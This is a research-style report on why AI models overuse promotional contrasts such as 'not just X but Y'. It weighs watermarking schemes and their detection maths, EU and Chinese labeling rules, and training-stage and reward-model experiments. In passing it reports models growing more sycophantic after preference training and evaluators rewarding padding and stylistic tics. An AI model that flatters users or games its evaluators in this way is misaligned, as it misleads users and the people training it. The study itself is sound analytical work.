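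The closest thing to an admission concerns punctuation. 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the company had added more em dashes because users liked them. If that is right, a company can spread a habit on purpose, but Altman's stated motive was to please users, which fits the reward explanation.

The claim that the phrases happen to identify AI text is much easier to defend. 99% Invisible reports that young internet users call the em dash the "ChatGPT hyphen", and that one of them, luxegen, warned viewers of a video not to be "caught out" by it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that companies selling AI detectors look for "tells" such as the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and frequent use of "quietly". It calls this "fundamentally different from checking for a watermark".

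One phrase is weak evidence, though. If a short text is equally likely to come from a person or a model, and Pangram's threefold estimate is right, one "not just X but Y" sentence raises the odds that a model wrote it to about three to one. The odds would probably be lower for advertising, where people write slogans like this too.

The third claim is a proposal in TechCrunch's *Against pseudanthropy*, which argues that all AI text should have "a distinctive characteristic that anyone can recognize" and suggests using rhyme.

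### Keyed word lists

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published one of the foundational watermarking methods in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Methods of this kind act when the model chooses its next token, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday explain in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026).

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. Normally it would convert these scores directly into probabilities.
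2. A program combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to split the vocabulary, apparently at random, into a green list and a red list.
3. The program adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws a token from the adjusted probabilities. For the next position, the program makes a new split.
5. Later, a detector with the same key rebuilds each split and counts how many tokens in the text were green.

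Adding δ to the scores of the green tokens multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by e^δ. If green tokens start with half the total probability and δ is 0.62, the odds rise from 1:1 to about 1.86:1, so about 65% of the chosen tokens will be green.

Now suppose that a detector examines a 200-word passage and finds 130 green words, counting each word as one token for simplicity. The lists cover half the vocabulary, so an unmarked passage should have about 100 green words. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually strays by chance, is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. The result is therefore

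z = (130 − 100)/7.07 = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2

standard deviations above the expected count. An unmarked passage would reach 130 only about once in 75,000 times. If marked text from this model is 65% green on average, a count of 130 is about 9,300 times as likely in a marked passage as in an unmarked one. For comparison, the single "not just X but Y" sentence was three times as likely.

This calculation assumes that each word provides new evidence. Advertising often repeats itself, and a word that follows the same predecessor always falls on the same list, so a repeated slogan could raise the count by accident. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) tests this method but counts each distinct pair of context and token only once, and uses the exact binomial probability instead of the z formula.

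Short texts are a bigger problem for product copy. Even a six-word headline made up entirely of green words would be weak evidence of a watermark, because one in 64 unmarked headlines of that length would match it by chance. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for its newer method. When set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Taglines and button labels are far shorter, so a watermark would be of little use in the texts where the promotional style is most obvious.

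### Schemes that replace the random draw

A chat model normally uses a random number to choose among suitable words. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a scheme that leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only where the random numbers come from. The key and the preceding text determine a number u between 0 and 1 for each possible word. The program then picks the word with the largest value of

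u^(1/p)

where p is the word's probability. Suppose a model is about to describe an app and gives "clear" a probability of 60% and "simple" 40%. If the key produces 0.5 for "clear" and 0.7 for "simple", their values are about 0.32 and 0.41, and the program writes "simple". In another context the numbers will be different. Over many contexts, "clear" wins 60% of the time, exactly as it would have without the watermark.

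The detector doesn't need the probabilities. It recalculates u for each word in the text and adds up −log(1 − u), as *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* describes. In unmarked text this averages 1 per word, so 200 words total about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. Marked text scores higher because words with a high u are more likely to be chosen. If every choice were between two equally likely words, the average would be 1.5 and the total about 300. That is seven standard deviations above the unmarked total, so the signal can be strong even though no word has become more common.

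Anthropic compares methods like this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players wouldn't notice a difference, but someone who knew pi could later look at the moves and recognize where they came from.

Google DeepMind described a related method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in October 2024. It chooses each token through a tournament. The program draws several candidates from the model's usual probabilities, so a likely token may enter more than once. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a score for each candidate, called a g-value. Candidates with higher g-values advance until one is left. More rounds make the mark stronger. The detector recalculates the g-values of the tokens in a text and averages them.

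A single match in SynthID-Text shows why the watermark needn't change how often a word appears. If "clear" has a 60% probability and "simple" has 40%, two random draws produce "clear" twice 36% of the time, "simple" twice 16% of the time, and one of each 48% of the time. The key affects the result only when the two words differ. Over many contexts it favors each word equally often, so "clear" wins 36% plus half of 48%, which equals its original 60%. According to Nemecek and colleagues, SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that alters the probabilities and behaves more like a keyed word list.

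OpenAI's method, textGrain, also preserves the averages. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee explain in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) that it sorts the vocabulary into random groups and uses the key to favor some of them at each step. A budget limits how much of the model's natural randomness the key can use up, which reduces repetition but weakens the signal.

### Why these methods wouldn't produce slogans

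Kirchenbauer's method raises or lowers a word's probability depending on the word before it. With the boost in the example, "effortless" becomes about 30% more likely after a word that puts it on the green list and about 30% less likely after a word that puts it on the red list. The split is random, so over a long text these changes roughly cancel out for every word. Counting words would reveal no obviously overused ones, which is why the detector needs the key.

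Tests on actual prose support the same conclusion. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found that it affected the prose no more than a change of seed, the number that starts the random draw. Google compared marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, and Anthropic reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no significant difference. Those ratings don't measure how promotional the text was, and Google was testing its own product. Still, if the watermark made plain answers read like advertising, at least one of these tests should have shown a visible difference.

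Some writers object to watermarking on principle. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) treats any hidden influence on word choice as damage to the prose. A writer who thinks "grey" and "overcast" are never interchangeable has a reason to dislike a model using a watermark key to choose between them. But a chat model without a watermark uses a random number to make the same choice, so the objection applies to how these models write in general. It also concerns small differences between suitable words, and a watermark that preserves the model's word probabilities on average doesn't make it more likely to write "Every great business begins with a single invoice" instead of "Create an invoice."

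If a watermark's key stays fixed, a model may give more similar answers when it receives the same prompt again, which can resemble a tic. Developers can reduce this by varying the seed. A user who asked for ten headlines in separate conversations might see one headline more often than they would without the watermark. That headline would be no more likely to be promotional, however, because the key doesn't favor any style.

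A company that cared only about detection might also prefer vague writing, regardless of the particular words, though nothing suggests that any company has trained a model with that aim. A watermark works best where the model has many acceptable choices. In Anthropic's example, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", only "Mathematica" is right, so the key can't affect the choice. An error message that must name a full disk and a lost file also leaves much less choice than a vague sentence about ideas and growth. The methods described here mark whatever the model was going to write, without making it longer.

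### If the list never changed

The watermark explanation is more plausible under a method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2023, which splits the vocabulary once and uses the same green list everywhere. Nemecek and colleagues say this makes the watermark more robust to editing but easier to reverse-engineer. The changes no longer cancel out, so every word on the list becomes more common throughout the model's writing, and anyone with enough text could notice the increase.

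Some of the measurements could come from a watermark's list of favored words. In research papers, "rather than" became far more common while "instead of" declined, as might happen if only the words of the first phrase were on the list. Most tells are also specific to one company's models, and companies with separate keys would have separate lists. A new key could also explain why a habit disappears in a model's next version.

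The size of the excess is harder to explain. With the boost used in the example, no token can become more than 1.86 times as likely at any step. Even if both words of "rather than" were on the list, the phrase could become at most about 3.5 times as common, but GPT-6 Sol used it 18 times as often as the original authors did. A company could choose a stronger boost, but that would also make the rest of the list more likely. The list contains about half the vocabulary, and words such as "Tuesday" and "storage" are as likely to be on it as "seamless".

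A random list would also include promotional words and plain ones at about the same rate. Of 40 words typical of sales copy, such as "effortless" and "elevate", a random half of the vocabulary would contain about 20, so about 20 would become more common and the rest rarer. The chance that all 40 ended up on the list is less than one in a trillion. The telltale expressions that Druck and others found are instead concentrated in a few kinds, such as corrections, intensifiers and superlatives.

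Some patterns, such as describing abstract things as if they were people, have no fixed words to put on a list. "Your ideas deserve room to grow" and "a song doesn't ask" share this pattern but hardly any vocabulary. Groups of three can also be made from almost any words. A token list could make some examples more likely and others less likely, but it couldn't favor the pattern itself.

If a company wrote the list by hand and filled it with slogans, the watermark would work poorly. The test depends on ordinary human text containing listed words at a known rate. Human sales copy would contain them far more often, so the detector would often flag it as AI-written. Anyone could also fake the watermark without a key by writing phrases like "not just".

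### The hidden spaces of April 2025

In April 2025, Rumi Technologies reported unusual space characters in text from new ChatGPT models, especially in longer outputs such as essays. The characters looked like ordinary spaces but had different codes. Many people took them for a watermark, partly because OpenAI had reportedly just begun testing watermarks on images. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* reports that OpenAI told Rumi the characters were not a watermark but a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning". Aragon Research was not fully convinced, because the characters seemed to follow a system.

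The system could have been ordinary typesetting. One Hacker News commenter pointed out that the examples included "FY 2025" and "$8.7 billion", where a careful typesetter uses a special space to keep a number and its unit on the same line. A model could learn that convention from well-formatted documents. On OpenAI's forum, Patrik and another user later discussed the same character in GPT-5's text as a display problem, because it made words look squeezed together.

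OpenAI's reply didn't explain how reinforcement learning produced the habit, and outsiders can't check it. But the episode is a useful comparison for the promotional phrases, because training can produce a regular pattern in a model's output, even an invisible one, without anyone intending it as a signal. Anthropic and OpenAI also both say that the watermarks they now use add no hidden characters.

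### What the companies have said and released

OpenAI had a working text watermark for years before it released one. In the blog entry *4th August 2024*, Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the company's internal documents. A survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In a separate survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69% thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark.

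After the report appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had worked on the method. Its documents called the watermark "99.9% effective", according to The Verge Today's *Openai chatgpt text watermark cheat detection tool*, but the company worried that determined people could get around it and that it might stigmatize AI use by people who aren't native English speakers. OpenAI also feared losing customers over the invisible watermark, so it would have had even more reason to avoid a visible one.

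OpenAI changed course in October 2026. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents a phased plan and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo quotes the company as saying it is "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". Only approved researchers and expert organizations can apply to use the detector, because OpenAI is concerned about missed watermarks and false alarms.

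The three largest American developers now have the following arrangements.

| Company | Method | Which text carries the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Text from Gemini's consumer products since 2024 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Text from every Claude model released after August 2, 2026, worldwide, with no way for users to turn it off |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Text that ChatGPT and Codex write for eligible users in the EU, in a rollout that began in October 2026; elsewhere, only text from some models when business customers turn it on |

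These dates don't fit the idea that the phrases were planted as a watermark. Barron's found "it's not just X, it's Y" spreading through corporate documents in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's watermark was still unreleased and Anthropic had not yet introduced its own. GPT-6 Astra has the twelvefold excess of corrective phrasing, yet outside the EU its text has no watermark by default. Developers have also been trying to remove well-known tics, which would make little sense if they relied on them as a watermark.

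A secret watermark wouldn't need promotional phrases. A company would want the watermark to stay secret, and published methods can hide one in text without using slogans. A company could still have marked its text secretly, and there is good reason not to rely on companies' word alone. Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders can't verify much of what companies say about their watermarks, including how they assign keys.

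### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to give its output a machine-readable mark and make it detectable as AI-generated. The European Commission published guidelines on these duties on July 20, 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). The law doesn't prescribe a single method, and a voluntary code of practice accepts watermarking among other techniques. About 190 organizations had signed the code by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

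Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), so the transition period has just ended. Companies don't have to mark content generated before August 2, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*.

Much interface text may fall outside the marking duty. According to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, the duty to make text detectable applies "with the exception of very short text". A button label is surely very short, and a headline probably is, but a full product description may not be.

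Businesses that publish AI text have a separate duty to tell readers when a model wrote text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty wouldn't cover most product pages, though it could cover some corporate writing. In *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises companies to look closely at public reports and commentary that touch on consumer safety, public health or economic developments.

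China's rules focus more on visible labels. The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, require chatbots and AI writing services to put a notice or symbol at the beginning, end or another suitable point in the text, or a notice in the interface around it. Files must also carry metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them for text. A provider can leave out the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labeling and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

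Neither set of rules requires a particular writing style. A slogan would not satisfy either one, because it isn't a notice that a model wrote the text, and because software that searched for it would also flag ads written by people, such as DiGiorno commercials.

### Proposals for a mark that readers can recognize

Ordinary readers can't check for a keyed watermark because they don't have the key or, in OpenAI's case, access to the detector. For this reason, a TechCrunch essay proposes rhyme as a watermark. Rhyme works in most languages, people can hear it as well as see it, and a model can produce it immediately. The essay argues that few people would bother to submit homework in verse. Some internet commenters similarly argue for keeping the existing phrases, since they think a recognizable machine style is useful even if human writers then have to avoid it.

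Salvaggio objects to that last drawback. If readers shame anyone whose writing resembles a chatbot's, people will give up contrasts and other devices that help them reason. Existing tics are also an unreliable mark because they differ between companies and versions, so readers would have to keep learning new ones.

Rhyme would avoid some of these problems in essays and news articles, but it would work poorly in product copy. Rhyme was among the most common devices in the slogans Padmore classified, so a person could easily have written a rhyming tagline. In an error message, rhyme would make the instructions harder to follow, just as promotional wording does. A short visible notice, like the one China requires, tells readers that the text is AI-generated without changing its wording.

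## At which stage of training the habits appear

The promotional style should already appear in base models if imitation or word prediction explains it. If raters' taste is responsible, promotional phrases should become much more common during RLHF or DPO.

Even if the base model rarely produced promotional phrases, the training data could still be partly responsible, since preference training can amplify even a few slogans learned from advertising. Juzek and Ward's Llama comparison showed that some words become more common after pre-training, but it had no checkpoint between SFT and DPO, so it couldn't separate their effects.

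### The Mandarin contrast in five model families

Peng and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints of small open models and counted the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" in 12,518 answers. The checkpoints came from five model families, each with a base model and a version after SFT. Two families from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 (built on Meta's Llama 3.1), also had a version after DPO.

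The construction became more common at every step. The table gives the change in uses per 10,000 characters, on prompts that both versions answered.

| Model family | Change from base to SFT | Change from SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | Not tested |
| Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | Not tested |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | Not tested |

DPO added more than SFT in both families with a DPO version, and about eight times as much in Tülu 3. This fits the reward explanation. The DPO comparison is also fairer than the SFT one, because the SFT and DPO versions both received the prompts in their usual chat format. The base models received a plain question-and-answer layout, so some of the rise from base to SFT could come from the change of format.

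But the steps are tiny. Tülu 3's increase at DPO is one extra use in about 65,000 characters. On the same prompts, the five commercial models ranged from 1.10 to 3.13 uses per 10,000 characters, so even the largest step in the table is 15% of the lowest commercial rate. Two of the SFT results are also fragile. OLMo 2's rise becomes a fall if the analysis excludes answers that hit the length limit, and much of MiMo's rate comes from answers that repeat the construction many times.

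The comparison with people uses a slightly different scale, which counts uses of the contrast per 10,000 Chinese characters. The rate was 0.942 in the human texts and between 2.38 and 8.68 for the commercial models. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints stayed below 0.5, and the highest reached 1.41. Most of these open models therefore used the contrast about half as often as people or less, and even after preference training they remained well below the commercial models.

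These low rates are a problem for the word-prediction explanation. Only two checkpoints exceeded 0.5, so at least three of the five base models did not. Peng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for 725 of the prompts, low enough that word-by-word hedging should have led to overuse. The test isn't decisive, because Llama and OLMo learned mostly from English and may write Chinese awkwardly. Few of the prompts resembled a request for sales copy, which also limits the test.

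It is also unclear why DPO raised the rate. In Tülu 3's 271,958 preference pairs, the construction appeared in 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones. In OLMo 2's 376,910 pairs, it appeared in 253 preferred answers and 200 rejected ones. After Peng and colleagues adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text, neither dataset showed a clear preference for it (odds ratios of 0.95 and 1.04, where 1 means no preference). A few dozen extra examples among hundreds of thousands seem unlikely to affect a model much. DPO may have made the answers more emphatic in general and increased the use of the contrast as a side effect, but nobody has tested this.

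### "Rather than" in Tülu 3

A second experiment used Tülu 3 in English and found no such rise. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* repeated its paper-writing test with three versions of the model, taken after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The researchers used 100 source papers, half from 2019 and half from 2026. They then excluded nine papers that the SFT version had refused to write or had produced only as stubs.

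| Writer | 2019 sources: papers with "rather than" | Uses per 1,000 words | 2026 sources: papers with "rather than" | Uses per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 9 of 45 | 0.07 | 44 of 46 | 1.11 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 3 of 45 | 0.04 | 11 of 46 | 0.44 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 6 of 45 | 0.09 | 12 of 46 | 0.22 |
| Tülu 3, final version | 3 of 45 | 0.04 | 13 of 46 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 of 45 | 0.75 | 45 of 46 | 1.03 |

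The other recent Claude and GPT models also used the phrase in nearly every paper. Tülu 3 used it in a minority of papers at every training stage, and no more often at the end than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). "X, not Y" was almost absent throughout.

The sample is small enough that a modest rise could have gone unnoticed. Across all 100 papers, the three versions of Tülu 3 wrote "rather than" 23, 21 and 26 times. A large rise would have been clear, because at GPT-6 Sol's rate the final version's papers would have contained the phrase more than 300 times.

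Several differences could explain why Tülu 3's rate rose at DPO in one experiment but not in the other. The phrases are in different languages and don't have quite the same function. Even similar phrases can change independently: in the research papers, "rather than" spread while "instead of" declined. The Chinese prompts covered general questions, language exercises and writing tasks, while the English prompts were only for research papers. Peng and colleagues also had about a thousand answers from each version, which makes a very small change easier to detect. Tülu 3's papers were few and short, averaging between 1,300 and 1,700 words when the prompt specified 6,400.

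More importantly, both experiments found that Tülu 3 didn't overuse "rather than" at any stage of training, unlike current commercial models. Its age may be part of the reason. Tülu 3 builds on a Llama model from 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the same year, didn't overuse the phrase either. Whatever made the phrase so common may be something commercial developers began doing later.

### Other habits in base and assistant models

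Studies of other features find a much clearer change after pre-training. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took passages of about 500 words from 12,000 human texts, including fiction, news and podcast transcripts. They asked six models to continue each passage for 500 words in the same style, then compared the result with what the person had written next. The models were the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 in two sizes, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

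The base models used most of the 66 grammatical features in the study at close to human rates. The assistant models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people did. They also used more nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "consumption". GPT-4o joined words or phrases of the same kind with "and" 1.9 times as often as people did. Of the features studied, this is probably the closest to the promotional habit of listing things in threes.

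Vocabulary changed in the same way. The larger assistant version of Llama 3 used "palpable" 47 times as often as people did. Base models also overused some words, but mostly by chance. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because a single text repeated the name 308 times. Model size had little effect on these patterns.

These results suggest that the excess comes from assistant training, since the base models learned from the same web text but didn't show it. But Reinhart and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training, and none of the features they measured counts "not X but Y". *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports less varied grammar and vocabulary in newer assistant models than in people or older base models, so the difference could come from the models' age as well as their training.

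Anand and colleagues found that an AI detector flagged nearly all assistant text and little base text. To check whether prompt format was responsible, they gave three pairs of models identical plain prompts. The detector still flagged the assistant versions more often, by 31 to 90 percentage points. It also flagged 99% of the texts by the final version of Tülu 3, which seldom uses "rather than". Assistant training can evidently produce an easily recognizable machine style without the contrast habit, so evidence about AI style in general can't show where that habit comes from.

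Assistant training can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted em dashes in essays by the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model wrote four in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the assistant version wrote none. GPT-4.1 wrote 10.62 per 1,000 words on the same kind of task. Four dashes are very little evidence that training removed the habit, but the gap between the Llama assistant and GPT-4.1 is large, and Freeburg attributes it to differences in training after the base model. Testing that would require the base version of a model that overuses em dashes, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released theirs.

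Later training stages can strengthen or weaken a habit. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended behaviors that Tülu 3 had picked up from its SFT examples. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, in no pattern the researchers could predict, but the behaviors generally persisted. A finished model's frequent use of contrasts could therefore have begun with its SFT examples, even if preference training later increased it.

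### A retraining experiment that could find the source

The open models tested so far don't reproduce the commercial habit, so researchers can't use their checkpoints to find out where it comes from. A decisive experiment would need a model that has the habit and whose training researchers can change one part at a time.

Peng and colleagues outline such an experiment for preference training. Every version of the model would start from the same SFT model and use the same prompts and amount of training. Only the preference pairs that contain the construction would differ. One version might train on the winning answer "This isn't just a calendar. It's a shared plan for your team," and another on the edited answer "This is a shared plan for your team." If the first version then wrote more contrasts than the second, the construction in the pairs would be the cause.

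The same method could test the other explanations.

| Comparison | Result | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and human sales copy from before ChatGPT | The base model uses more contrasts | Word prediction or AI text in the training data |
| SFT on original answers and on answers without needless contrasts | The first model uses more | The example answers |
| DPO on original pairs and on edited pairs | The first model uses more | A preference for the phrase in the pairs |
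| The SFT model and DPO on edited pairs | The DPO model still uses more | A preference for something that accompanies the phrase, such as polish |
| Base model before and after reinforcement learning on math | The rate rises | Training on checkable answers |

The first difficulty is producing the habit. Training on a current commercial model's answers would probably produce it, but only by copying, so the example answers should come from people or from a model without the habit. The preference pairs should come from the kinds of raters and LLM judges that companies use now. If the habit still didn't appear, the cause would probably be some other part of commercial training.

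Much of the remaining testing is already practical. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeated Ai2's published training of a small OLMo 2 model, with 866,138 SFT examples and 378,301 preference pairs, but changed the seeds that control the random choices in training. Similar repeated runs would show whether a difference in slogans comes from the edited data or from chance. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* describes 13 related checkpoints of Olmo 3, six of which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Researchers could use those six to test the suggestion that models learn contrasts by reasoning aloud.

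*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a different habit, agreeing with the user, and reports that Olmo 3's rate of such agreement more than doubled after DPO. To trace the cause, the researchers trained the SFT model separately on two parts of the preference data. In the part that caused more agreement, the dataset's creators had marked a large model's answer as better than a very small model's without having raters compare them.

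If large models write more contrasts than small ones, training on pairs that mark the large model's answer as better could teach the habit even though no person or judge had ever preferred it. A jump at DPO would therefore not be enough to attribute the habit to raters' taste. The experiment would also have to include pairs that people had actually compared.

To draw conclusions about product copy, researchers should test every version of a model on headlines, product descriptions, empty screens and error messages. They should also check whether the context calls for each contrast, as Peng and colleagues did in Mandarin. If one version used a contrast in 5% of its product descriptions and another in 10%, about 430 descriptions from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, before allowing for variation between training runs.

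OpenAI and Anthropic could answer part of the question sooner by running these prompts on their own saved checkpoints. That would show when the habit appears during training in the models that have it, but they would still need to retrain a model to find out which data or rewards caused it.

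## Whether evaluators reward the phrases themselves

A product description that says "This isn't just a calendar" may beat a plainer one only because it is longer, more accurate or more informative. A reward model trained on many such comparisons could still learn to score the "isn't just" phrasing highly. To test whether an evaluator (a human rater, a reward model or an LLM judge) rewards the phrase itself, researchers have to keep the rest of the description the same.

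### How to isolate a phrase

The cleanest method is to compare a minimal pair, two versions of a text that differ in only one feature. One pair isn't enough to test a contrast, as these invented versions of a tagline show.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | It's not a calendar but a plan the whole team shares. |
| Reordered | It's a plan the whole team shares, not a calendar. |
| Without the contrast | It's a plan the whole team shares. |
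| Length control | It's a plan the whole team shares on every device. |

The original and the reordered version make the same claim in nearly the same words, so a difference in their scores should come from the order. Comparing the original with the version without the contrast tests the whole construction, but removing the contrast also shortens the line and cuts some content. The length control replaces the missing words with others, but these add new content, and a rater may simply like the part about devices.

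Preference datasets contain hundreds of thousands of choices but few pairs of answers that differ only in a single phrase. So researchers compare how often evaluators choose answers with and without the phrase, adjusting for length. They can't adjust for qualities they haven't measured, such as accuracy or a friendly tone.

### Reward models and the order of the contrast

Peng and colleagues edited commercial models' answers to test the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five open reward models scored each original answer, a version reordered as "Y, not X", and a version with only Y.

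Three of the reward models (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) scored the original order higher in 68.3% to 76.8% of the untied pairs where the decision tree had classed the contrast as optional. ArmoRM's scores also favored the original, but less strongly, and InternLM2's favored the reordered version.

The originals might have been better in some other way, so another language model rated the versions on up to 24 general qualities. Peng and colleagues then looked only at pairs with identical ratings on every applicable quality, including pairs where the context didn't call for the contrast. The table gives the share of untied pairs in which the original scored higher.

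| Reward model | "Not X, but Y" against "Y, not X" | "Not X, but Y" against Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 78% | 68% |
| Skywork | 73% | 69% |
| OffsetBias | 73% | 53% |
| ArmoRM | 55% | 69% |
| InternLM2 | 36% | 54% |

Each comparison had 57 to 71 pairs, including ties, so the figures between 53% and 55% don't show a preference. InternLM2's preference for the reordered version is also uncertain, since it comes from 28 wins against 16.

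Three reward models clearly scored "not X, but Y" above "X, not Y", which fits the style of slogans because the preferred order ends on the grander word. However, only one text in each pair had been edited, and an edit can leave a sentence slightly awkward, which would lower its score whatever the order. The results also can't explain why "X, not Y" became so common in GPT-6 Sol's research papers, since these models scored that order lower. Reward models might treat the English forms differently, but this test covered only Mandarin.

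### LLM judges and contrasts that nobody needed

Peng and colleagues also had two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compare the versions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. An average score of 1 would mean a strong preference for the original every time, 0.75 a weak preference and 0.5 a tie.

Both judges leaned toward the contrast over the shorter version with only Y, even though their instructions listed concision among the criteria. Claude's preference didn't depend on whether the context called for the contrast. It averaged 0.632 when the context did, 0.630 when nothing had raised X, and 0.638 when the answer had already ruled X out. GPT-6.1 Sol's preference was much weaker, at 0.519 when nothing had raised X, and it didn't depend on the context either.

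Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also labeled which contrasts were needed, and people then reviewed its labels. It could evidently tell needed contrasts from unneeded ones when asked directly, but this had no visible effect on its choices between whole answers. Errors in the labels could hide a small effect, since even trained annotators didn't always agree on them.

The commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title rejects an idea that nobody had raised. An LLM judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately". Of the three reward models with a clear order preference, two scored it above the reordered version, but only one scored it above the version without the rejected idea. All three scored the original highest for the swimmer's speech, where the contrast has a purpose.

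That difference between the two examples hardly appears in the averages across all five reward models. The original's advantage over the reordered version was practically the same for needed and optional contrasts. Its advantage over Y alone was 0.015 standard deviations larger for needed ones, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Evaluators like these would give "This isn't just a calendar" about as much credit as a contrast that corrects a customer's misunderstanding.

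### How much of the reward is for length

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* has the best control for length. The study took 424 sentences with "rather than" from research papers, 90 of them from 2019, and made two edited versions of each. One deleted the "rather than" clause. The other, the length control, replaced it with a clause written by Claude Opus 5.5 that contained no contrast and was within one word of the same length. Four Skywork reward models then scored each version as a reply to a user who gave the preceding sentence and asked for the next one.

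| Reward model | Points gained from the "rather than" clause | Points gained from the control clause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

The control clause produced 54% to 70% of the gain, so most of the reward was for having more text in that position. The remainder isn't trivial, because in the usual formula for reward scores, a lead of 0.26 points corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons, and a lead of 1.13 to winning 76%. Differences in how positive the sentences sounded didn't explain this remainder.

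The remaining gain could come from what the clause says. Each sentence had only one control, and the original writers may have chosen a more relevant point than Claude did. For the sentences from 2019, only two of the four models clearly preferred the original to the control. If the models rewarded contrast itself, the 2019 sentences should have gained too, although 90 sentences may be too few to show it.

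Two annotators had marked uses as annoying or legitimate. With clause length held fixed, three of the four reward models gave higher scores to the uses that one annotator found annoying. The other annotator's labels showed no such pattern. The researchers suggest that preference training can't penalize repetition across responses, because each comparison covers a single response. A rater may find a contrast thoughtful in one headline, but a visitor to the finished website may see the same construction on every page.

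The reward for length depends on the task. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including three of the four Skywork models, on school mathematics problems. A language model padded correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model favored the padded answers, but several newer ones penalized them so much that they more often chose a wrong answer instead. A short extra clause can therefore raise a score even though heavy padding lowers it, so a test on taglines would need its own length control.

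### What raters choose in preference data

Reward models learn from preference data, so the same researchers looked for contrasts in four public datasets. GPT-4 chose the winning answers in UltraFeedback, GPT-4o chose them in the Tülu 3 data, and people chose them in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for length. A ratio above 1 means that answers with the phrase won more often than answers of the same length without it.

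| Phrase | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| "Instead of" | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| "Not only", "not just" or "not merely X but Y" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| "Not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |

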